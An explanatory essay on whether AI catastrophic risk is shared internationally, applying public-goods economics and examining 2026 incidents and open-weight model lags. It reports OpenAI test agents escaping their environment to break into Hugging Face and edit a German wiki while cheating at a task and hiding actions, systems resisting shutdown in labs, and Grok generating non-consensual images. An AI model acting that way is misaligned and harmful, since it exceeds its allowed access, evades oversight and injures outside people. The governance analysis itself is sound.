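# Why catastrophic AI risks affect every country, and whether one country's dissent undermines shared safety measures

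## What it means to say that AI risk is shared

Risks from artificial intelligence (AI) range from bad advice to very large-scale loss of human life. The most serious concern general-purpose AI, which can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas earlier programs each did one job. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain how developers build these systems in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. A developer passes a very large body of data through a network of simple processing units, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

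A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies in a few countries do it. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale, up to and including extinction. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three ways advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe: weak actors could use it to cause destruction they were once incapable of, strong actors could use it to concentrate power, and people could lose control of it. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's direction and people cannot readily stop them. All three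 risks are non-local, meaning the harm can fall on countries that had no part in causing it. For example, a company in one country can train a model that helps someone in a second country attack a third.

### Two claims that sound like one

Many writers infer the need for joint action directly from the global reach of AI risks. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 stated that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line at the start of its introduction. A year after the declaration, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice and declared that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good"; Gardels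 prints their statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise bases a strong case for collaboration on harms that no jurisdiction can contain. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2026) argues that cooperation is the most rational choice because no country can deal with global challenges alone.

As a reason for governments to talk to each other this is fair enough. It becomes less secure when people draw a further conclusion, that any government which takes a more relaxed view of AI thereby endangers the rest. Two claims are in play here:

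(a) Harm from advanced AI can cross borders.

(b) A country that sees the risk differently weakens everyone's protection.

Claim (a) is about where harm falls, while claim (b) is about how protection is achieved and who could undermine it. Claim (a) is not enough to establish claim (b), because the first can be true when the second is false. An asteroid on course for the Earth would threaten every country, yet one space power could deflect it for all of them, even if the others doubted the astronomers' warnings. Claim (b) is very nearly true of smallpox, which also threatened every country and kept circulating until the last endemic case, which the Center for Global Development places in Somalia in 1977.

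A government affects other countries through what it does rather than through its opinions. The smallpox campaign needed governments to vaccinate, and they could do that without agreeing about why. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* recounts that the rival powers behind the programme used it to keep competing for influence in developing countries, even as they worked together through the World Health Organization (WHO). Agreement did not guarantee much either. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, an economist's study of why such campaigns succeed or fail, estimates that the benefits of eradicating smallpox were about ninety times the costs. Yet the WHO's members approved the initial budget by only two votes, and in the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

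Getting from (a) to (b) therefore requires assuming that a government's view affects its actions, that those actions affect the hazard, and that other countries cannot make up the difference. Any of these assumptions can be false. A country with no AI developers and few data centres may regard catastrophe as science fiction and add very little to the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point, that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere and that its success depends partly on whether it covers the actors and activities relevant to the hazard. Even the Venice scientists, despite their sweeping opening, allowed that national safety rules might vary. They asked states to make those rules comparable and to recognise one another's, and they wanted an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimal set of preparedness measures.

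Claim (b) is still true of some measures, where a single unwilling country can undo the work of all the others. The economics of public goods provides a fairly exact way to identify these measures.

### Minimum, maximum and sum

A public good is something that its supplier cannot stop anyone from enjoying, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. A stable climate is a public good. Fish in the open ocean are not, because a boat that catches them leaves fewer for other boats. A satellite network is not one either, because its owner can refuse to serve people who do not pay. Public goods invite free-riding, which is enjoying a shared benefit without bearing its cost. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A company that makes its systems safer bears the cost but captures only part of the benefit, and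 a state may underinvest in safety because it expects others to invest enough.

Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of what everyone contributes, although economists had traditionally assumed it was. For an aggregate-effort good, the amount that everyone in a group enjoys is the sum of their contributions. For a weakest-link good, it is the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. For a best-shot good, it is the largest contribution, as when many people search for something and only one needs to find it.

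Suppose three countries make safety efforts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 (no effort) to 1 (everything a country could do). Dividing the sum, 2.1, by three gives an average of 0.7, which keeps the aggregate-effort result on the same scale as the other two.

| Type of good | Rule | Efforts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 | Third country rises to 0.9 | Third country falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
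| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Aggregate-effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ (here divided by 3) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The reluctant country's effort of 0.3 severely reduces a weakest-link good, moderately reduces an aggregate-effort good and does not affect a best-shot good. Under the weakest-link rule, the two careful countries gain nothing from any effort beyond 0.3.

The average also gives the three countries equal weight, which exaggerates the harm the reluctant one does if it is small. If it accounts for 2 per cent of the activity in question and the others for 49 per cent each, the weighted average is 0.888, and its reluctance lowers the average by only about 0.01. Anomaly (2009) similarly observes in *Book Review* that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their absence from a climate change agreement to matter.

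The book under review was *Why Cooperate?* (2007), in which Scott Barrett, who also wrote the smallpox study, sorted global public goods by what their supply depends on. One of his types, mutual restraint, has no separate rule in Hirshleifer's scheme. It is a shared benefit that exists only if every country able to do a certain thing refrains from it, and Barrett's examples include the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing. Mutual restraint can also be written as a minimum, with 1 for a country that refrains and 0 for a country that does not, but the minimum covers only the countries able to do the thing. A country without the ability therefore cannot break the restraint, even if it objects. Restraint needs no financing, but Barrett considers it hard to enforce. He adds a type for coordination, such as common standards for measuring time, where participation only has to pass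 a threshold.

The rules also affect how much each country is tempted to shirk. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with the ordinary sum, undersupply is milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Under the minimum rule, a country that lets its effort slip below everyone else's lowers its own protection by the same amount, and other countries' efforts cannot make up the difference. Countries therefore have the least to gain from shirking on the goods that a single shirker can ruin. Under the maximum rule, each country would rather wait for another to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for them.

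That is reassuring only if every government wants the good to roughly the same degree, and governments with divergent perspectives may not. A government that values the shared protection less than the effort it must contribute will contribute nothing, and under the minimum rule everyone then gets nothing. Barrett finds a problem even among countries with identical interests. As other countries eliminate a disease, the last country faces a smaller risk of infection, so it has less reason to pay for vaccination. Vaccinating would complete the eradication for the whole world, but the country weighs only the benefit to itself. Barrett concludes that coordination will not always be enough and that eradication can require international enforcement.

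### How the types apply to AI

AI Impacts (2016), a research group, made an early attempt to apply Barrett's scheme to AI in a short post on "friendly AI", meaning a system far beyond human abilities that works safely and for everyone's benefit. The group classed the work of giving such a system the right values and keeping it under control as a best-shot good, much like asteroid defence. Some capable country would probably make a serious attempt, and all would gain. Stopping governments from seizing the benefits for themselves, however, would require mutual restraint. AI Impacts suggested that a taboo might develop around AI like the one on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even when a nuclear power was at war with a state that had none. A treaty among the countries capable of building such a system could perhaps help.

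The post assumed that governments would lead the development of advanced AI. Companies have led it instead, so a government's restraint now depends largely on what it requires of companies. The optimism about technical work also came with an important condition, that countries were not racing each other. The best-shot label fits only the discovery of safety methods, which follows the maximum rule. One laboratory can discover a method for everybody, but each developer has to apply it.

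In March 2025, two research bodies, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the paper by Blomquist and fifteen colleagues from Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues count breakthroughs in making systems robust, or in proving mathematically that systems behave as intended, as best-shot goods. They treat common standards for assessing safety as aggregate effort, and warn of "regulatory flight" (usually called regulatory arbitrage), in which developers move their work to places with less burdensome rules. They treat basic safety capacity and monitoring as weakest-link, and want both wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, on the model of disease surveillance.

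That last comparison seems too broad. Unlike a new disease, which can arise almost anywhere, a frontier model can be built only in some places, and Blomquist and colleagues allow that most of the risks may originate in a handful of countries. Their list of three types also omits mutual restraint, so an agreement not to train a dangerous model doesn't fit naturally into it.

The main safety measures fall into different categories. Safety research is best-shot as far as discovery goes, and rivals can share the results. Bucknall and colleagues relate that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because an accident on either side would have hurt both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws a parallel with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but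 collaborate on safety information. A government that declines to fund such research is free-riding, but it does not stop others from doing the work.

Incident reporting is closer to aggregate effort. Every report adds to what people know about how AI systems fail, and a country that doesn't report its incidents leaves a gap roughly as large as its share of them. The gap is far larger than that share if the country is the only one to have seen a new kind of failure.

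Limits on dangerous training are a form of mutual restraint. If one country able to train the forbidden model does so, the others have given something up and may have gained little safety in return. The security of model weights is a weakest-link good, like the securing of nuclear materials in Barrett's classification, because a thief will go to the worst-guarded copy. Here too, only some countries count toward the minimum, namely those that hold a copy of a frontier model. The level of protection is 0.3 if the country with an effort of 0.3 holds a copy, and 0.9 if it doesn't. A model can also get out without any theft if a developer publishes the weights, and the chance that somebody does so grows with the number of developers able to.

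Blomquist and colleagues find several difficulties with treating AI safety as a public good. The most awkward, which they call the "safety-capability paradox", is that some work that makes AI safer also makes it more capable. Better methods for interpreting what happens inside a model may improve oversight but also help developers build more powerful and riskier applications. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further and improves both safety and performance. A country in the lead may therefore keep its safety advances to itself, even though they could benefit every country.

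The problem affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Blomquist and colleagues think that testing protocols, incident response plans, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms can be separated fairly cleanly from capability, but that research on aligning models with human intentions cannot. Bucknall and colleagues, who studied what rivals could safely do together, favour shared protocols and verification, the methods that parties to an agreement use to check that the others are keeping it.

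The other difficulties are political. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build frontier models may find it easier to escape theirs. Companies may invest less in safety research if they must give the results away. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will hold back their development, as they suspected emissions limits would during the climate negotiations. Blomquist and colleagues see more than obstruction in such suspicions, and note that climate negotiators eventually responded to them with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

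### What countries disagree about, and where they stand

Countries can disagree about AI risk because they disagree about the facts. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench useless rules, while acting late may leave people exposed. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. One government can take that judgment as a reason to wait and another as a reason to act quickly, without either having misread it. More evidence might lead them to agree.

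Evidence will help less to resolve disagreements about priorities. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote in a foreword to the same report that safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called for fair access to computing power and data. A minister can hold that view and accept all the report's technical findings, while still disagreeing with others about how much safety matters relative to other goals and who should pay for it. Such disagreement also somewhat complicates the economic framework, because the appeal of public goods, as Anomaly remarks, is that everyone can recognise certain outcomes as beneficial whatever their moral commitments. Most governments would see avoiding an AI catastrophe as beneficial, but they may not agree on what they would give up to avoid one.

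Governments also disagree about who should govern. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* recommends that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI take on a guiding and coordinating role. A government could share all the fears behind such a proposal and still reject it, since states are particularly reluctant to accept authority above their own. Its domestic rules might be as strict as any other country's, but its refusal would weaken verification and any measures that depend on it.

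How much any of these disagreements harms other countries depends on what the dissenting country has. A developer country has companies that train frontier models. If it refuses a limit on training, the limit can fail outright, and if its security is lax, that can determine how well model weights are protected. A country that hosts computing power has data centres where domestic or foreign companies train and run models. It can offer a refuge from stricter rules elsewhere. Inspectors may also need its consent because, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* points out, the supply chain for AI hardware is global and checking compliance will probably require cooperation across it.

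Most countries are users, though their exposure differs widely. Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the rate was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A user country can withhold incident reports or fail to police misuse by its own residents, but it cannot train a frontier model in defiance of a ban. A country may hold more than one of these positions, and a user that builds large data centres becomes a host.

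Whether one government's dissent weakens everyone's protection therefore depends on how the harm would reach other countries, and on whether the safety measure relies on the weakest effort, the best effort, the total effort, or restraint by everyone able to act. It also matters whether the dissenting country trains frontier models, houses the computers, or uses what others have built. The country may object to the evidence, the cost or the authority behind the measure, and the effect depends on which it is and whether the objection changes what its companies and agencies do. If their behavior does change, the other countries may or may not be able to replace the missing contribution, pay for it, or protect themselves without it.

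## How harm crosses borders: two AI incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 test in practice claim (a), that harm from advanced AI can cross borders. Neither was close to a catastrophe, but each began with a company in the United States and reached people in other countries. Each also left a record of what other governments could do about it.

### Grok and the limits of a national ban

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, began producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Users could upload anyone's photograph and tell Grok to "undress" the person. Grok made thousands of these images an hour, some of them of children, according to *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an opinion article in Just Security.

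People could be harmed without using Grok. A user in Texas could have Grok alter a photograph posted in Jakarta, and the altered picture could be back in Jakarta a minute later. Official reactions in the first weeks of 2026 give a rough idea of how widely the harm spread. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor threatened legal action. French investigators raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents.

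None of these authorities could act far beyond its own territory. Indonesia's ban blocked Grok for people in Indonesia unless they disguised their location, but users abroad could still alter photographs of Indonesians. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which lets it make demands of companies that serve people in Britain but not control what they offer elsewhere. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter and was better placed than the others in one respect, because xAI had its headquarters in the state. Just Security still counts the letter as one response among many. A state official enforces state law, which has little effect on what users do in other countries.

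xAI responded by blocking the images "in jurisdictions where it is illegal", a phrase that a shorter version of the article in Geopolitical Monitor quotes. Just Security concludes that the global response failed and that the most permissive rules will set the floor. That is a little too harsh on the national regulators, who did get the product changed for users in their own countries. What they couldn't do was protect their residents from users elsewhere. Protection of this kind is close to a weakest-link good, since a person whose photograph is online is only as safe as the loosest country with access to the tool allows.

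Governments acted at different speeds and under different laws, but disagreement between them explains little of this, at least where children were concerned. Sexual images of children are not protected speech anywhere, which is why Just Security calls the affair an easy case.

Just Security proposes a standing Rapid Response Network that would bring together China and the existing AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, the European Union (EU), Japan, Singapore, India and Canada. Members would bind themselves to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. The larger economies would also sign notification agreements modelled on nuclear hotlines. A regulator that identified a widespread harm could then legally oblige its counterparts to respond, within the powers their own laws give them. These agreements would need no new treaty body, so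 they could start within months.

Such a network probably wouldn't have helped much with Grok. The images were public and the major governments responded within days, so they had the information but too little power over xAI. The duty to respond might have helped somewhat, but only as far as each country's existing law allowed. Faster warnings would have been more useful in the second incident, which hardly anyone knew about for some time.

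### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, the American company OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems in which a model uses computer tools to carry out long tasks largely on its own. The agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub where developers around the world download AI models and datasets.

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Had the agents altered a popular model, developers in every country could have downloaded the altered copy. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. In *The real danger in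 OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said OpenAI was lucky the breach had hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

The break-in is weaker evidence of cross-border harm than it looks, because much of the direct harm may have stayed in the country where it started. Hugging Face has French founders and users everywhere, but its headquarters are in New York. The clearest foreign victim was DseWiki, a German programming wiki far smaller than Hugging Face. In May and June, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits on the wiki, where they appear to have coordinated with one another. Nobody detected this until late August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

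Disclosure took anything from a few days to about four months:

| What the agents did | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Left over 15,000 edits on DseWiki | May and June | By early September |
| Took over Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses | From May | 16 September |
| Broke into Hugging Face's own systems | July | 16 July; OpenAI identified its models as the cause on 21 July |

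Hugging Face announced the intrusion the same week it detected it. OpenAI published preliminary findings five days later and promised a fuller account "in the coming weeks", which had still not appeared on 29 July (Fortune, 2026). The earlier probing became public only after outside researchers reviewed the agents' activity and Reuters reported it (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, CNA, 2026).

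A 48-hour rule might have shortened the five-day gap between the two companies' statements, if OpenAI had traced the activity to its own models by then. It would not have helped DseWiki, because the time limit for sharing information starts only when somebody notices the incident, and the people who ran the wiki had no security team.

Authority over OpenAI lay mostly with the United States. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records of the breach, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry by writing to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). These steps could produce evidence, and perhaps penalties, but they gave no foreign government a right to see what OpenAI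 handed over.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed a reporting requirement two months later. OpenAI did inform the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act obliged it to, but that future incidents may fall outside the obligation. Whether the obligation covers another incident, known as RubyGems, is already disputed. OpenAI filed no formal report on it, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that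 the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August, after the intrusion. It then found that the documents OpenAI had volunteered were insufficient and sent the company a request for information. It also sent one to Anthropic, another American developer, because an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) takes these details from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing, before the company has sold it. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) led with the questioning on 24 November.

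The EU can press such questions because OpenAI wants to sell to its 450 million people. Countries with smaller markets have less bargaining power. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, published a notice about the attack on 21 July, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). Many governments can do little more than warn their own organisations.

In September the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, published a brief about the intrusion, summarised in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel warned that a local failure could spread across borders, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic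 and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better incident disclosure, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

### What would carry a catastrophe abroad

Both incidents spread over the internet, and Just Security has argued elsewhere that harms from AI agents cross borders easily because so many agents operate online. A catastrophe might not spread in the same way, and the evidence may be stronger for some kinds than for others, so an engineered pandemic, an attack on infrastructure and a loss of control each need separate treatment.

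An engineered pandemic would cross borders with infected travelers. The evidence for this is very strong, since COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months of the first reported cases. It is unclear how much AI would help someone make a dangerous pathogen in the first place.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Biological AI tools are specialised models for work such as designing proteins, and the report rated 23 per cent of the best-performing ones as having high potential for misuse. But these findings are about models, and a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory.

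Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over several weeks, the participants attempted a set of core biology tasks in a laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

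This trial is the best evidence available on the question, and it is mildly reassuring, though less so than the headline result suggests. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks, and the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). The trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. It also did not test how much AI helps a trained biologist, who may be the more worrying case. There is strong evidence that an engineered pandemic would cross borders, but how much more likely AI makes one remains unsettled.

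Attacks on infrastructure spread across borders through computer networks and shared software, because a flaw in a widely used program exists in every country that uses it. The best example predates modern AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, and the White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

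The evidence about AI's role in cyberattacks has changed quickly. In February 2026, Just Security cited a finding by Bengio and colleagues that people were adapting AI systems into semi-autonomous attackers. By July, Hugging Face was describing an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI also points to tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models, including the one OpenAI had been testing, were increasingly able to sustain long and complex cyber operations.

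Attackers who can break into a technology company can't necessarily disable a power grid or a water supply. To cause lasting physical damage, they usually have to understand the particular equipment at the site, and operators can often switch to manual control. AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, lists disruption of critical infrastructure among the cross-border threats that agents could amplify, which seems a reasonable warning. There is good evidence that AI agents can carry out serious intrusions and that cyberattacks can spread across borders, but much less evidence that the two together would cause a global catastrophe.

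An AI system that escapes human control can itself spread harm across borders. An agent with internet access can act on computers in any country, and one that managed to copy itself could run wherever it found enough computing power. Shutting it down might then require help from the government of every country where a copy existed.

Whether the July incident counts as an early example of loss of control depends on how one interprets the agents' behaviour. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the system had not gone rogue, because it had a task and cheated at it. Hobbhahn thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, though he did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for the answers to the test, which is a narrow aim. The agents had acted outside anyone's direction,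 but people stopped them once they noticed, so the incident met only half of the definition of loss of control.

The UN panel offered two explanations. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody chose, which the agents pursue by deliberately breaking safety instructions and hiding what they do. A company can repair a badly secured test environment by itself, but if the fault lies in the training, every developer that uses similar methods may have it, in any country. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, noted in the UN summary that this was not the only time misaligned goals, meaning goals that the developers did not intend, had been observed.

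Earlier evidence came mainly from experiments. In a preliminary report released by the United Nations (2026) on 1 July, before the intrusion, the same panel had warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down in laboratory settings, and that science cannot guarantee continued human control. In the July incident, some of these behaviours occurred outside the laboratory, but the incident did not show that AI could evade a determined effort to stop it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control in its September brief, though it does not find the uncertainty reassuring either. This channel has the weakest evidence for the full catastrophe, although its evidence grew the most during 2026.

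### The objection that most AI harm is local

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, however capable it is. On this view, much of the harm from AI arises where people use it, such as in a hospital, bank or police force, and the authorities that already oversee those places should deal with it. A neighbouring country's relaxed attitude would then matter much less than claim (b) implies.

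Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to deliberate misuse. A request for a persuasive email may not reveal whether the email is for a marketing campaign or a fraud, so training the model to refuse is a poor defence. Email filters, browser protections and secure operating systems work better, and they work no matter where the email came from or which model wrote it. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to keeping powerful AI away from people who would misuse it. They think governments would struggle to enforce such restrictions.

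The two incidents support them in part. Hugging Face stopped the agents with its own defences, without a treaty or even OpenAI's help. The Grok incident fits less well, because nobody can install a filter that prevents a stranger abroad from altering their photograph, and the most effective place to stop the images was at xAI. Local defence depends on the victim controlling the thing under attack, so it works poorly against an attacker who needs only a picture.

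Not everyone can afford such defences. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days or weeks, while the volunteers at DseWiki, who may have had no one responsible for security, missed theirs for months. Countries differ at least as much. The 2021 *Global Health Security Index* rated 195 countries' readiness for epidemics on a 100-point scale, giving the United States 75.9 and Somalia 16. The scores are an imperfect guide, since the United States still had a very high death toll from COVID-19, but they reflect a real gap in resources. At the end of 2021, when most people in rich countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a single dose.

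Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is a reason to help poorer countries build up their defences, not to restrict AI everywhere. That is a fairly good reply for cyberattacks, because a hospital that keeps its software up to date is safer whether or not the hospital across the border does the same, unless both depend on a supplier that doesn't. The reply is less convincing for a pandemic, because such help takes years to work and a weak health system can miss an outbreak for weeks. By the time anyone identifies the disease, travellers may already have taken it to countries with excellent laboratories, which will have missed the period when it was easiest to contain.

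## Open-weight models: one country's release reaches all the others

xAI could change what Grok produced because Grok ran on computers that xAI controlled. A company that has published a model's weights has no such control over the copies, and no government can call them back.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the controls a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. A company that offers its model only as a service can monitor requests, ban users, repair a failed safeguard, and withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. A developer can train a model to decline harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI considers the resulting risk of misuse irreversible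 for models with dangerous capabilities.

Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison, but that it may resist attempts to trick it better than other Chinese models do.

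The cost of hardware limits who can use such a model at full strength. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) puts that cost at millions of dollars for the most capable models. This is a real obstacle for a lone amateur but a small one for a government or a well-funded criminal group. The hardware needed for a given level of capability also falls over time. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI, whose studies appear on the page *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

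People can download open models from any country, so the most capable one released anywhere sets the capability available in every country. This is the best-shot rule, in which the largest single contribution sets the level for everyone, applied to a hazard instead of a benefit. Protection depends on mutual restraint, because even a country with strict rules is exposed to whatever the most permissive capable country lets its companies publish.

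### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, and the gap is usually measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

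For cybersecurity, the lag seems to be longer. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model on its index of hacking ability. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months, using two kinds of test. On short tasks that each call for a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

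| What the test measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | Leading open models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |

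These numbers depend a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, covered 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public test questions. If so, the longer figure is more accurate. Progress is also uneven. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its July estimate could not be used to predict when open models would make the same jumps.

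### What a delay buys

Suppose a government finds that a new model from one of its companies can break into well-defended networks, and temporarily bans its release. The ban protects everyone until it ends or an open model with the same ability appears in another country, whichever comes first. If the open model appears after 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range, a three-month ban gives three months of protection, but a twelve-month ban gives only 6.5. For the remaining 5.5 months, attackers everywhere can use the open model, and the ban mostly costs the company its sales.

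In practice the delay may give more time than that. Open developers learn partly from closed models, for instance by distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. China's commerce ministry called this a common practice worldwide, including among American companies, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (translated by the newsletter Sinocism). Developers abroad can't distil a model they can't use, so holding it back may also slow them down. The published lags also start from a model's public release, though Raschka notes that the company may have had an equally good model in private for some time.

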